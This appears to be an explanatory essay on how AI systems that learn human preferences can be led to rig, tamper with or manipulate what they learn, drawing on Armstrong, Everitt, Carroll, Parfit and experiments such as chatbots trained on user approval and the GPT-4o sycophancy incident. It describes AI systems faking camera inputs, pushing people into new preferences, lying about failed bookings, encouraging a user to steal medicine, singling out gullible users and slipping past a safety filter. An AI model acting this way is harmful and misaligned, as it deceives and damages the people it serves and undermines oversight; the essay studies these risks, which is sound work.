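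An unriggable process that is influenceable can become riggable when the AI receives extra information. Suppose the child finds the mother's diary and becomes 90% sure that she will say "banker". Asking her is now worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1, while asking the father is still worth 5.5, so the process is now riggable. If the child found the ghost's diary instead, it would learn as much about the father's answer as about the mother's. Armstrong concludes that an unriggable process that stays unriggable under extra information is uninfluenceable.

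### Accepting a certain loss

An AI with a riggable process may choose a policy that is certain to score worse than another under every reward function it is considering. Suppose again that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", but that asking the mother now reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get from asking the father. Yet asking the father would have scored 10 instead of 9 under the banker reward function, and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor reward function.

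Armstrong and colleagues proved that an AI with an unriggable process never accepts such a loss if it follows its best policy. They also proved that, for every riggable process, we can keep the structure of the process but replace the candidate reward functions so that the best policy involves a guaranteed loss. Whether a particular riggable AI accepts such a loss therefore depends on which reward functions it is choosing between.

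### What someone would have said

Designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by having the AI learn from what would have happened under some fixed default policy. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with the example of a reward function in an envelope. An AI that must maximise the function someone wrote there an hour ago can't influence that function. If it must maximise whatever function the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write one that is easy to maximise and put it in. But if it must maximise the function the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the AI on, writing its own doesn't help it.

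For a default policy π, the rule η becomes

$$P(R \mid \eta_\pi, \mu) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi, \mu)\, P(R \mid h, \rho)$$

The AI considers which histories π would have produced in environment μ, and what the original learning process would have inferred from them.

The researchers tested this on the career example in a 4-by-3 grid. The father is one square west of the agent's starting point, the mother is two squares east, a pile of money is one square north, and a stethoscope is one square south. The money is worth 10 to a banker, and the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor. Each turn reduces the reward by 0.1. Until the agent asks a parent, it gives each reward function a probability of 50%.

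A standard agent learned from whichever parent it asked first. A counterfactual agent had the default policy of going straight to the mother, so it took the correct career to be the one she would name. Both agents found their policies by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the value of each action in each situation. The researchers ran it 1,000 times for each set-up, with these results:

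| What the parents would say | Standard agent | Its score by its own reckoning | Its score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | Takes the money at once: 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope at once: 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and follows his advice | 5.2 | 2.45 | Asks the mother and follows her advice: 5.0 |
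| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father and follows his advice | 5.2 | 5.2 | Does the same: 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent knows what the mother will say but walks over to ask her anyway, because only her actual answer can make it certain about banking. This lowers its reward by 0.4 under both reward functions. In the second row, it avoids asking, like the AI in the cake example, because asking would commit it to being a doctor, while not asking keeps the money worth half of 10. In the third row, it asks the father because he is closer, although he gives the wrong answer half the time.

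Armstrong and colleagues counted the mother's answer as correct because the default policy was to ask her, so the comparison favours the counterfactual agent by construction. The experiments show that a simple learner finds the bad policies the theory predicts, but not how to choose a default policy when nobody knows whose answer is right.

### Tampering with the reward function's input

An AI that can't affect which reward function it has may still be able to falsify that function's inputs. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) studies both kinds of interference with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. An AI can have an incentive to influence something only if a path of arrows runs from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. Such a path makes the incentive possible but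 not certain.

In one example, a robot should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. In one version, the reward function wrongly favours rocks at first, and a user corrects it if the robot passes by. The robot can also change the rewards itself by stepping on certain squares. A standard reinforcement learner does best by making rocks and diamonds both worth 1 and collecting everything. This resembles rigging, since the robot's actions determine what it gets rewarded for.

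In another version, the reward function counts the diamonds that the robot's camera shows in the goal area, and the robot can add fake diamonds to the camera's view, as if by taping small pictures to the lens. Its best policy is to fill the view with fake diamonds and then go to the goal area. The reward function stays the same throughout, so the robot cannot rig it.

Everitt and colleagues suggest applying the reward function to the robot's beliefs about the world instead of to the camera image. A robot that knows it has taped a picture of a diamond to its lens doesn't believe a real diamond is in front of it. This works only if the reward function interprets the robot's beliefs correctly. The approach would not help in the heroin case, where the AI's beliefs about the world are already accurate.

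The paper classes assistance games as "direct learning". Under three assumptions, the AI's only reason to influence the evidence that H's words and actions provide is to make it more informative:

- The evidence has no effect on the rest of the world.
- The reward doesn't depend on the evidence.
- The evidence reveals nothing about how the world works.

The operation that requires H's consent violates the second assumption, because H's answer partly determines whether the operation is good. Even if all three assumptions hold, an AI could interrogate H by force to get better evidence.

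### Why uninfluenceable learning is not enough

A commenter on *learning and manipulating learning* doubted that the mathematical property of uninfluenceability matches what its name suggests. Suppose an AI's reward function counts how often its human teacher smiles, and its learning process gives this function a probability of 1 whatever happens. The AI can't influence which reward function it has, but it has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that makes people smile.

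Unlike the smile-counting AI, the AI in *Heroin model* does learn, but its learning process is also uninfluenceable. It learns from how H would react with and without a forced dose. The AI can choose which reaction happens, but it can't change how H would react in either case. The rationality law, which serves as the rule η, maps these two facts to the compound preference $U(++,-)$ whether or not the AI forces the dose.

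The counterfactual method requires the AI to use the reward function it would have inferred if it had left H alone. This doesn't change the outcome, because the AI could predict both reactions before it acted, so that function is also $U(++,-)$.

Christiano and Shah argued that a proper Bayesian wouldn't rig what it learns, and this AI doesn't. Its mistake is in η, which its designers supplied. The AI can't correct this mistake from data because it never observes H's true reward function, as Everitt and colleagues also note. They add that the usual noisily rational model doesn't describe evidence that the AI has tampered with. The false law may even lead the AI to ignore H's attempts to correct it, if it judges them uninformative.

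*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) raises a similar doubt about the off-switch game, a model in which an AI always defers to humans because it is unsure what they want. Neth argues that an AI might not value learning, and that even one that does might not learn our actual preferences.

The two guards are a simple example of learning the wrong thing. Armstrong says that an AI has a proper learning process if it immediately asks one of the guards at random and takes the answer as the truth. If it asks the liar, it will give death to people who want cake.

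Designers who discover that their law is false will want to replace it. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". To keep the process uninfluenceable, the designers would have to get a great deal right in advance, including exact definitions of terms such as "asking" and "parent".

Everitt and colleagues propose a partial solution. Their AI plans as if its present learning process will never change, so it has no reason to prevent or cause a change. If the learning goes wrong, the user can turn it off and set the reward function directly. In the heroin case, someone would have to notice the problem before the AI gave H the first dose.

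## Brain surgery and changed preferences: which human, at which time

The AI in the heroin model misreads one identifiable person, H. A real program receives keystrokes, speech and video, and its designers have to specify which of these count as H's actions. The law "H knows their true reward function and is noisily rational" doesn't specify this. In *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, Armstrong argued that if H is not well defined, brain surgery on the person becomes a valid and optimal way to maximise the reward.

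His earlier example with Mindermann shows how much the missing definition matters. In it, remaking H scored only 10.4, against 10 for leaving H alone, because the AI assigned a 99% probability to the new preference not being what H really wanted. If the law counts whoever wakes up after the operation as H, that uncertainty disappears and surgery scores the full 100.

A commenter on the same post separated this from the problem of human error. Even if someone acted on their values with perfect rationality, an AI could damage that person, and their actions might then no longer reflect their values. The commenter concluded that the AI needs limits on its actions before it knows what the person values, and pointed to research on robots that learn to move an arm without breaking anything. But it is much harder to say whether a changed person has been damaged than whether an arm is broken, which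 engineers can easily agree on.

### Candidate definitions of H

Designers could define H in several ways, which have different consequences for an AI that wants a high score:

| H is | Does surgery to create an easy preference pay? | Does it pay to put a rock in H's place? | Does the AI follow H's later changes of mind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever occupies this body | Yes | No | Yes |
| Whatever sends the signals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
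| The person as they were at the start | No | No | No |
| Anyone linked to that person by a continuous psychological history | Only if the change is gradual | No | Yes, if the change is gradual |

Hospitals and courts mostly identify people by their bodies, and someone who changes their mind keeps the same body. The philosophical essay *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* gives a practical reason for treating a person as one agent. You may want to do many things but end up doing one, so you have to settle the conflicts among your motives. But the person who wakes up after the surgery also has one body and has to settle on one action, so this reason applies to them too. The essay also discusses people whose brain hemispheres can function separately because a surgeon has cut the nerves between them. After that operation, "whoever occupies this body" may not pick out a single source of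 behaviour.

The second definition is probably closest to what a programmer would write by default, since a program can easily check which input a signal came from. It allows the AI to do almost anything, such as operate on H, pay someone else to sit at the keyboard, or type the answers itself.

A commenter on Armstrong's heroin model suggested imagining that the AI, instead of drugging the person, replaces them with something whose preferences are easier to satisfy, such as a rock. The commenter argued that if heroin in effect replaces one person with another who has slightly different preferences, Armstrong's result is trivial and has nothing to do with whether people are rational. Armstrong replied that we may well feel that heroin replaces someone's preferences, but an AI can't learn this by observation, because a compound preference would explain the behaviour equally well.

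An AI that assumes rationality can also attribute preferences to a rock. The rock never moves, and neither would a perfectly rational agent that preferred staying put to everything else. The AI can therefore conclude that the rock has this preference, and satisfy it indefinitely with no effort.

If H means the person as they were at the start, the AI gains nothing by creating new preferences, because only the old ones count. This definition can also keep the AI from forcing heroin on the person, provided that what the person does after a forced dose does not count as H's behaviour. The AI would then know only that H mildly avoids heroin when left alone, and in the heroin model that was enough to make it refrain.

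It is hard to say when H's behaviour stops counting as evidence of H's preferences. If designers exclude everything after the first moment, the AI can't learn from H at all. If they exclude only behaviour that drugs or surgery have corrupted, they need to know what corrupts a person. The AI may also still operate on H to serve H's old preferences, unless those include not wanting such an operation. For example, if H wanted to quit smoking, the AI might remove H's ability to enjoy cigarettes.

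The last definition follows a view of personal identity that Derek Parfit defended in *Comments* (1986). He held that a person's continued existence consists only in psychological and physical connections, with no deeper fact behind them. On a purely psychological version of this view, H continues to exist as long as each stage keeps most of the memories, intentions and values of the stage before. Sudden surgery breaks this continuity, but gradual surgery may not. If the AI replaces 1% of H's remaining original values every day, H hardly differs from one day to the next, yet after 300 days only about 5% of the original values are left.

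Designers could decide whether someone is still H by comparing them with the person at the start instead of with the person yesterday. But then someone who grows up, or changes their religion over twenty years, may also stop being H. Psychological connections between the earlier and later person come in degrees, so the designers have to choose a threshold, and an AI that gains from changing H has a reason to change them as much as the threshold allows.

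Parfit also thought that compensating someone at one time for a loss at another is as problematic as compensating one person for another's loss. If he is right, the happiness of the person after the surgery may not make up for the loss to the person before it, even if both are H. The designers therefore need to specify both who H is and how to weigh H's preferences at different times against each other.

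### Preferences that really change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem. It begins with Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget what she said and order fast food. Each request reflects what she wants at the time, so the assistant has to decide whether to obey the earlier Alice or the later one.

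In their model, a person has a cognitive state θ, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they judge what the AI does. Each θ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. Unlike the θ of an assistance game, this one can change, and the AI's actions can change it. If the world is in state $s_t$, the person is in cognitive state $\theta_t$ and the AI takes action $a_t$, the probability of what comes next is

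$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI knows all the reward functions and how its actions change θ. They define each reward function as whatever the best available learning technique would infer from the person in that state, so each still depends on a bridging law. But even an AI that knew exactly what the person wanted at every moment would need to know which moment's preferences should count.

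The main example is Bob. At each step the AI can show him conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100 and being left alone at 10. As a conspiracy theorist, he rates being shown them at 100 and being left alone at −100. In each state, he applies these ratings even to times when he will be in the other state, so natural Bob doesn't want to be shown conspiracy theories even if he comes to like them.

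Suppose the AI scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that step. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward:

$$\sum_{t} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The first act of influence costs 100, and each later one earns 100. The result depends on the horizon, the number of steps the AI plans for:

| Steps | Influencing Bob every time | Leaving him alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
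| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Influence therefore yields more reward over any horizon longer than two steps. A stronger objection from natural Bob would only lengthen the horizon required. If he rated the first act at −10,000, the AI would still influence him if it planned for 113 steps or more. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person with two possible reward functions, where the change from one to the other is permanent. An AI with a long enough horizon will bring about the change if the average reward afterwards is higher than any it could achieve without the change.

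The AI in the heroin model gave H the drug because it falsely believed that H had wanted it on those terms all along. The AI in Bob's case knows that Bob objects and that it will be changing his mind.

Designers might try to avoid the problem by treating Bob's cognitive state as part of the world and giving him a single, fixed reward function that depends on it. Armstrong's compound preferences work in much the same way. Carroll and colleagues reply that if each step is still scored by the state Bob is in at the time, this is the same as real-time reward. Otherwise, the designers still have to choose how to score each step.

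### Comparing one self with another

A defender of real-time reward could say that if the numbers are right, Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes we can add up rewards over time and compare the ratings of different selves. If we treat the ratings as votes, natural Bob can block ten steps of influence by lowering his rating of the first act to −801. Influenced Bob can then overrule him by rating each later act at 200, and neither has a reason to stop exaggerating.

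They also give a case in which the AI changes someone although both the original and the influenced self would rather be left alone. In the original state, being left alone is worth 5 per step and being influenced is worth 0. In the influenced state, being left alone is worth 25 and being influenced is worth 20. Over ten steps, leaving the person alone yields 50. Influencing them at every step but the last yields 0 on the first step, 20 on each of the next eight and 25 on the last, for a total of 185.

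The second reward function is the first with 20 added to every value, so the two selves have the same preferences. But the extra 20 determines what the AI does. The AI's choice in the heroin model depended on the same kind of constant.

### Scoring by what the person wanted first

An AI could instead judge every step by the preferences the person had at the start:

$$\sum_{t} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

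This protects natural Bob, since the AI never gets credit for the views it could give him. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI meets him, it will keep him that way. If he later drifts back to his natural state and asks it to stop, it will influence him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Measuring Bob's preferences again from time to time may not help, because as long as the AI keeps him in that state, he will say he wants to stay there.

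A cooking game illustrates the contrast. A human and a robot put onions into pots and deliver soup on plates. At first the human enjoys only the deliveries, but they come to enjoy whatever they do, and after handling one onion they like both jobs equally. Each soup takes three onions, so someone who likes handling onions has more to enjoy. If the robot scores outcomes by the human's current preferences, it might block the plates until the human gives up and carries onions. A robot that uses the initial preferences instead might keep the human away from the onions in case they come to like them, even when handling an onion would help them both win.

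Initial preferences can also give the AI a reason to change someone. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. His AI can motivate him to become one, but he then finds that he hates it. If the AI scores outcomes by Derek's original ambition, it pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though each step as a poet scores −10 by his new preferences.

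### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that designers might choose, including the two just described. The constrained objective and the last one in the table are their own proposals.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection, so it influences Bob even over a single step |
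| Initial reward | The person at the start | Locks in existing views and can push Derek into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been at each moment without the AI | Can't help anyone improve on that natural course, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI must not alter how their preferences develop | Often leaves the AI nothing to do |
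| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Makes the AI less capable and still allows influence that works in one step |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designers choose | Requires the designers to know the right set, and can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become, each with a veto | Often leaves the AI nothing to do |

The name ParetoUD combines Pareto efficiency with "unambiguous desirability". A policy π is unambiguously desirable if every reachable self rates it at least as highly as having the AI do nothing:

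$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta$$

Here $EU_\theta$ is the expected return according to $R_\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the AI must choose one that it can't improve for one self without making it worse for another.

This objective allows some influence. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor as a future cook and Taylor as a future teacher would disagree about which career is better, but both would agree with the present Taylor that staying stuck is worst. The AI may therefore encourage either career.

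Carroll and colleagues tried the objectives on five small examples and rated the resulting behaviour, though they accepted that readers might rate it differently. Every objective except their own two led to behaviour they rated as bad in at least one example, and their two left the AI doing nothing in most of the examples.

ParetoUD gives a veto to every self the AI could create, including those it never will. If the AI could operate on H's brain and turn H into someone who hates being given breakfast, that hypothetical person could veto making breakfast for the real H. So as the AI gets better at changing people, it may have fewer ways to help them.

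### Parfit's addictive drug

Philosophers argued about adding up a person's satisfied desires long before anyone worried about AI doing it. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, considers theories on which your life goes better the more your desires are fulfilled. Chris Heathwood reports in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that most or all who hold such theories agree that fulfilling a stronger desire does you more good.

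Parfit imagines injecting you with an addictive drug. From then on, you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful, but it becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. You will always have plenty of the drug. The injections don't feel good or bad either, and the rest of your life continues as before.

You would probably rather not be an addict, and you would always regret having become one. But this desire may be much weaker than your craving for the drug each morning. If the regret counts for −2 a day and each satisfied craving for 10, the drug adds 8 a day, or 2,920 a year, to a life that is otherwise the same. Parfit thought it implausible that the drug had made your life better in any way, and concluded that we should not simply add up desires.

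He considered a simple repair, ignoring any desire that you would prefer not to have. This would exclude the morning cravings, but also too much else. Someone in great pain has a strong desire not to be in that state, and would prefer not to have that desire. If we ignored the first desire, we would have to say that pain can't be bad for them.

Parfit preferred to count only global desires, which are about your life as a whole or a substantial part of it. Your desire not to become an addict is global, and so is your desire to be cured once you are one. The morning cravings for the drug don't count separately, because you already took them into account when you formed your global desires.

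This works well for Parfit's drug because the addict never comes to approve of the addiction. It helps less with Bob, because his preference about his life as a whole changes too. Natural Bob wants never to see conspiracy theories, while influenced Bob wants always to see them. An AI that can operate on people could also change their global preferences.

Another reply, close to scoring by initial preferences, is that the drug can't benefit you because it serves no desire you already have. Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, distinguishes theories that judge each possible life by the desires you would have in that life from theories that judge every life by the desires you actually have.

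Parfit argued against judging what is best for you only by your actual desires. Suppose you stay at home to read *King Lear* and are glad all evening that you didn't go to a party. Judged by your actual desires, staying at home was better for you. But if you had gone to the party, you might have been just as glad that you hadn't stayed at home. By the same reasoning, each evening would have been better than the other. Parfit therefore thought we should compare how strongly you would prefer each evening if you had chosen it.

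But Heathwood gives a case that supports the opposite view. A billionaire offers you a new life in a city that doesn't appeal to you, with friends you don't want and a career that doesn't interest you. You can never go back to the people you know now. A pill will gradually make you want all of it and stop missing your old life, and far more of your desires will be fulfilled than if you had refused. He suspects that very few people with a reasonably good life would even consider the offer.

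The pill also shows how easily an AI could satisfy a definition of H based on psychological continuity. The pill works gradually, so the person who ends up content in the new city may well count as H.

According to *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, taking such a pill could be worse for someone who wants to honour their present attachments, even if it would satisfy more of their desires over a lifetime. The post also considers a compromise in which the pill would be good for the person, but a moral rule forbids giving it to them against their will. It describes this as odd, because the rule would stop us from doing what is better for someone on their behalf. Designers face a similar problem when they add a ban on manipulation to an objective that rewards it.

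Heathwood (2005), in *The problem of defective desires*, defends the simpler view that satisfying our actual desires is good for us, even if someone has aroused those desires artificially. He argues that such desires either aren't really defective or are defective in a way the theory can allow for. But he mentions Parfit's drug in a footnote as a possible case of artificial arousal and doesn't discuss it, so his defence doesn't settle that case.

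A defender could also say that only what attracts us is good for us, and that the addict is driven to seek the drug without finding it at all attractive. That would explain why the morning injections seem worthless. But an AI that learns from behaviour observes only that the addict seeks the drug, so it would need a further assumption to tell compulsion from attraction.

Parfit also describes theories on which some things, such as being deceived, being manipulated or losing our liberty, are bad for us whether or not we want to avoid them. If manipulation is bad in this way, an AI can't make it good for H by making H enjoy it. But the AI could not discover this from H's preferences, because on such a theory what is bad for H doesn't depend on them.

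### Strawberries and heroin

Armstrong gave a more ordinary example in his 2020 exchange with Shah. Someone feels sick at the thought of eating strawberries and says, correctly, that they wouldn't enjoy them. The AI knows that after a few tries strawberries would become this person's favourite food. It persuades the person to try some, and they come to love strawberries.

Most of us would not object to this. But if we replace the strawberries with heroin, the AI has made someone want a drug they had refused. In both cases the person first avoids something, then has it because of what the AI did, and afterwards seeks it out. A bridging law based only on this pattern has to treat the two cases alike.

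Armstrong suggested that, for a sufficiently powerful AI, arguing with someone could be almost the same as forcing them. If it can predict which words will make someone give in, it can be as sure of the outcome as if it had drugged them. The difference between arguing and forcing may therefore not separate acceptable changes in preference from unacceptable ones. Forbidding all changes in taste wouldn't solve the problem either, because an AI that followed such a rule might stop people from trying new foods, or even from learning how tastes develop.

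Carroll and colleagues make the same point with an example that has the same rewards as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want. Once she has exercised, she is full of energy, glad of the nudge, and wants the AI to nudge her whenever she is tired in future. Tired Diana rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10, while energetic Diana rates them at 100 and −100.

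Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone but nudge Diana. The AI can't do both if its objective depends only on the rewards and on how its actions change the person, because the two cases are identical in these respects.

One objection is that the description leaves out what makes the cases different, such as whether the AI relies on falsehoods or whether the person could easily have refused. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on such omissions, but think it would be very hard to get all the relevant information from people and put it into the model. Armstrong's conclusion is compatible with the objection, since he thought the bridging law had to include our judgement of what distinguishes forcing heroin on someone from talking them into trying strawberries.

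Carroll and colleagues also suggest letting people rate changes in their preferences as well as the AI's actions. Someone could then say in advance that they would be happy to acquire a taste for strawberries but not for heroin. This would help with any change the person had thought of. But preferences about change can change too. After his conversion, Bob may be grateful for it, and the designers would have to decide whether his gratitude counts.

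## What trained AI systems show about the incentive to change people

A company that trains a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings has in effect decided that gratitude like Bob's counts. It relies on the crude bridging law that if the user approved of an answer, the answer helped them. Recommender systems that learn from clicks rely on a similar law. The behaviour of these systems gives some evidence about which parts of Armstrong's argument hold outside his models.

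None of these systems works like the AI in that argument, which infers a person's preferences and then plans how to satisfy them. Developers train a chatbot on feedback by making answers like the highly rated ones more likely, which doesn't require the chatbot to infer what the user wants. If it learns to manipulate people, that is evidence that the law rewards manipulation, but not that an AI would reach the same behaviour by reasoning about preferences.

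### Clicks

Before researchers studied this incentive in chatbots, they studied it in recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos someone sees next. Carroll and colleagues point out that a recommender trained by reinforcement learning is usually rewarded at each step for engagement, such as clicks. People click according to their tastes at that moment, so the system in effect maximises real-time reward, the objective that led to Bob becoming a conspiracy theorist.

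By 2023, two groups had demonstrated an incentive to influence users in simulated recommender systems, one led by Carroll and the other by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Charles Evans. Simulating users requires assuming how their tastes respond to what they see, so the results depend on that assumption. On a real platform, a rise in clicks on conspiracy videos could mean that the system changed people's tastes, but it could also mean that the system found people who already liked those videos, or that tastes changed for some other reason.

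### A chatbot trained on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots directly on the approval law. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. Another language model, instead of a real person, played the user and rated each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-downs, adjusted the chatbot accordingly, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

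They did this in four settings:

| Setting | What the simulated user rewards | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for something harmful they badly want to do, such as drinking or stealing | To encourage them, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | Not hearing that the booking tool has failed, which they can't see for themselves | To claim success, talk them out of the trip or carry on as if nothing had happened |
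| Advice | A good experience after trying something harmful that they were unsure about | To leave out the risks, which makes them more likely to try it |
| Politics | Agreement with their opinions | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets was thinking of taking medicine from work and selling it to buy more tickets. The trained chatbot called her plan clever and told her to track the stock so that nobody would notice.

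Before training, the chatbot rarely did anything harmful, apart from giving some bad advice and agreeing too readily about politics. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Google's Gemma-2 models also learned it, including one that is more than three times the size of the Llama model.

The advice setting comes closest to the heroin model. For example, a user who has never smoked asks whether to try smoking. The chatbot nudges them into trying it, they enjoy it, and their enjoyment raises the chatbot's ratings in the rest of the conversation. But Williams and colleagues stipulated that the user would have a good experience, which they accept is unrealistic, much as Armstrong stipulated that H would seek more heroin.

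They also avoid saying that the chatbots changed anyone's preferences. They call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and contrast it with tampering, which would involve deeper and more lasting changes to what a user wants or values. Someone who thanks a chatbot for a booking that doesn't exist has the same preferences as before and doesn't know that the booking failed. Most of the experiment therefore supports the claim that a false law can make harmful behaviour score highest, and is weaker evidence about whether changing people raises the score.

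### Singling out a few users

Most people wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging them to steal, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Most users gave sound feedback, but some were "gameable", with profiles that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

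A made-up example shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose every user rates honest advice 7, while gameable users rate encouragement 9 and everyone else rates it 2. A chatbot that treats all users alike averages 7 if it is honest and 2.14 if it encourages them. But if it can tell the users apart, it can encourage the 2% who are gameable and be honest with the rest, for an average of 7.04. The gain is tiny, but nothing in the ratings counts against it. So even if the approval law is true of 98% of people, the ratings can still reward a chatbot for harming the other 2%.

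The chatbot learned to target gameable users even when their profiles did not describe them as gullible. In another version, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest, and the chatbot learned to target the users who liked red. It learned this faster than with the original profiles, perhaps because being told that someone was gullible had made it more careful. When the profiles and opening messages were identical, it had to tell users apart by the rest of the conversation and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

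### Attempts to fix the chatbot

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into each round. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data.

The researchers then tried four versions of a filter that used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones it missed.

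In the booking setting, the filter had access to the failed tool calls, and its instructions described hiding an error from the user as deception. The chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. But it was still rewarded for user approval, so it learned to ask users whether they really wanted to make the trip, which was harder for the filter to recognise as manipulation.

Standard tests did not reliably reveal the problem either. The trained chatbots often scored about the same as the original on tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxic language. When only 2% of users in training were gameable, the scores did not differ. Safety training improved the scores but did not make the chatbot much less harmful in the therapy setting.

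The researchers also let one chatbot write out its reasoning before it answered, and in that reasoning it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. This resembles the AI in the heroin model, which concludes that it is helping. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches an answer, so we can't conclude that the chatbot believed it was helping.

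The main alternative explanation for these results is that the researchers built in the weakness that the chatbots exploited. They wrote the prompts that made some simulated users gullible, and they made the booking tool fail every time. They claim only that such behaviour can emerge under plausible conditions, and they don't estimate how common it would be. They also cite a 2024 study by Wen and others in which training on human feedback led models to mislead people about whether the models' answers were correct.

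These chatbots also learned from conversations of only one or two turns. When the researchers tried up to ten turns, training became unstable and the chatbots did not become significantly more harmful. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a chatbot would accept a bad rating now to change a person so that they give it better ratings later, as the AI does with Bob.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI had a related problem with real users. It released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April and began withdrawing it on the 28th. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

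The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The test measured ratings, preferences and usage, so it relied on the same law as the new reward signal and could hardly show that the law was wrong. Its other evaluations generally looked good too, but none of those OpenAI used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI overruled them because users had liked it.

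The testers' own sense of how a good assistant behaves gave them evidence that the trial lacked. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, they supplied a normative assumption.

The incident doesn't show how much the ratings alone contributed, because the same update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it newer data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the explanation doesn't report that the model changed anyone's preferences or singled out vulnerable people.

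OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier the same week, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help if people later recognise that an answer was bad for them, but it could make matters worse if the answer changes their judgement, because they may go on approving of it.

### Approval and regret in real conversations

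Both outcomes appear in the data that Sharma, McCain and colleagues collected from users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for *Who's in Charge?* (2026). They looked for conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, value judgements or actions. For example, the chatbot might confirm that a user was the target of a conspiracy, call the user's partner a narcissist, or write every message the user sent to someone they were dating.

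Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind of distortion.

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, whether the risk concerned beliefs, value judgements or actions.

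The pattern changed when the transcript showed that the harm had already happened. Conversations in which people had acted against their own values got far fewer thumbs-ups than average. Some of these users had sent a message the chatbot had drafted, then regretted it and made comments such as "it wasn't me". But conversations in which people had adopted a false belief still got more thumbs-ups than average, and most of those users showed no sign of doubting the belief.

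Collecting ratings later would therefore help detect messages that people come to regret, but not false beliefs that they keep. It would not protect Bob either, because he is grateful for his conversion.

These ratings don't prove that users prefer harmful answers. People who come to a chatbot for reassurance may be easier to please, and Sharma and colleagues could not see how the same people would have rated a more careful answer.

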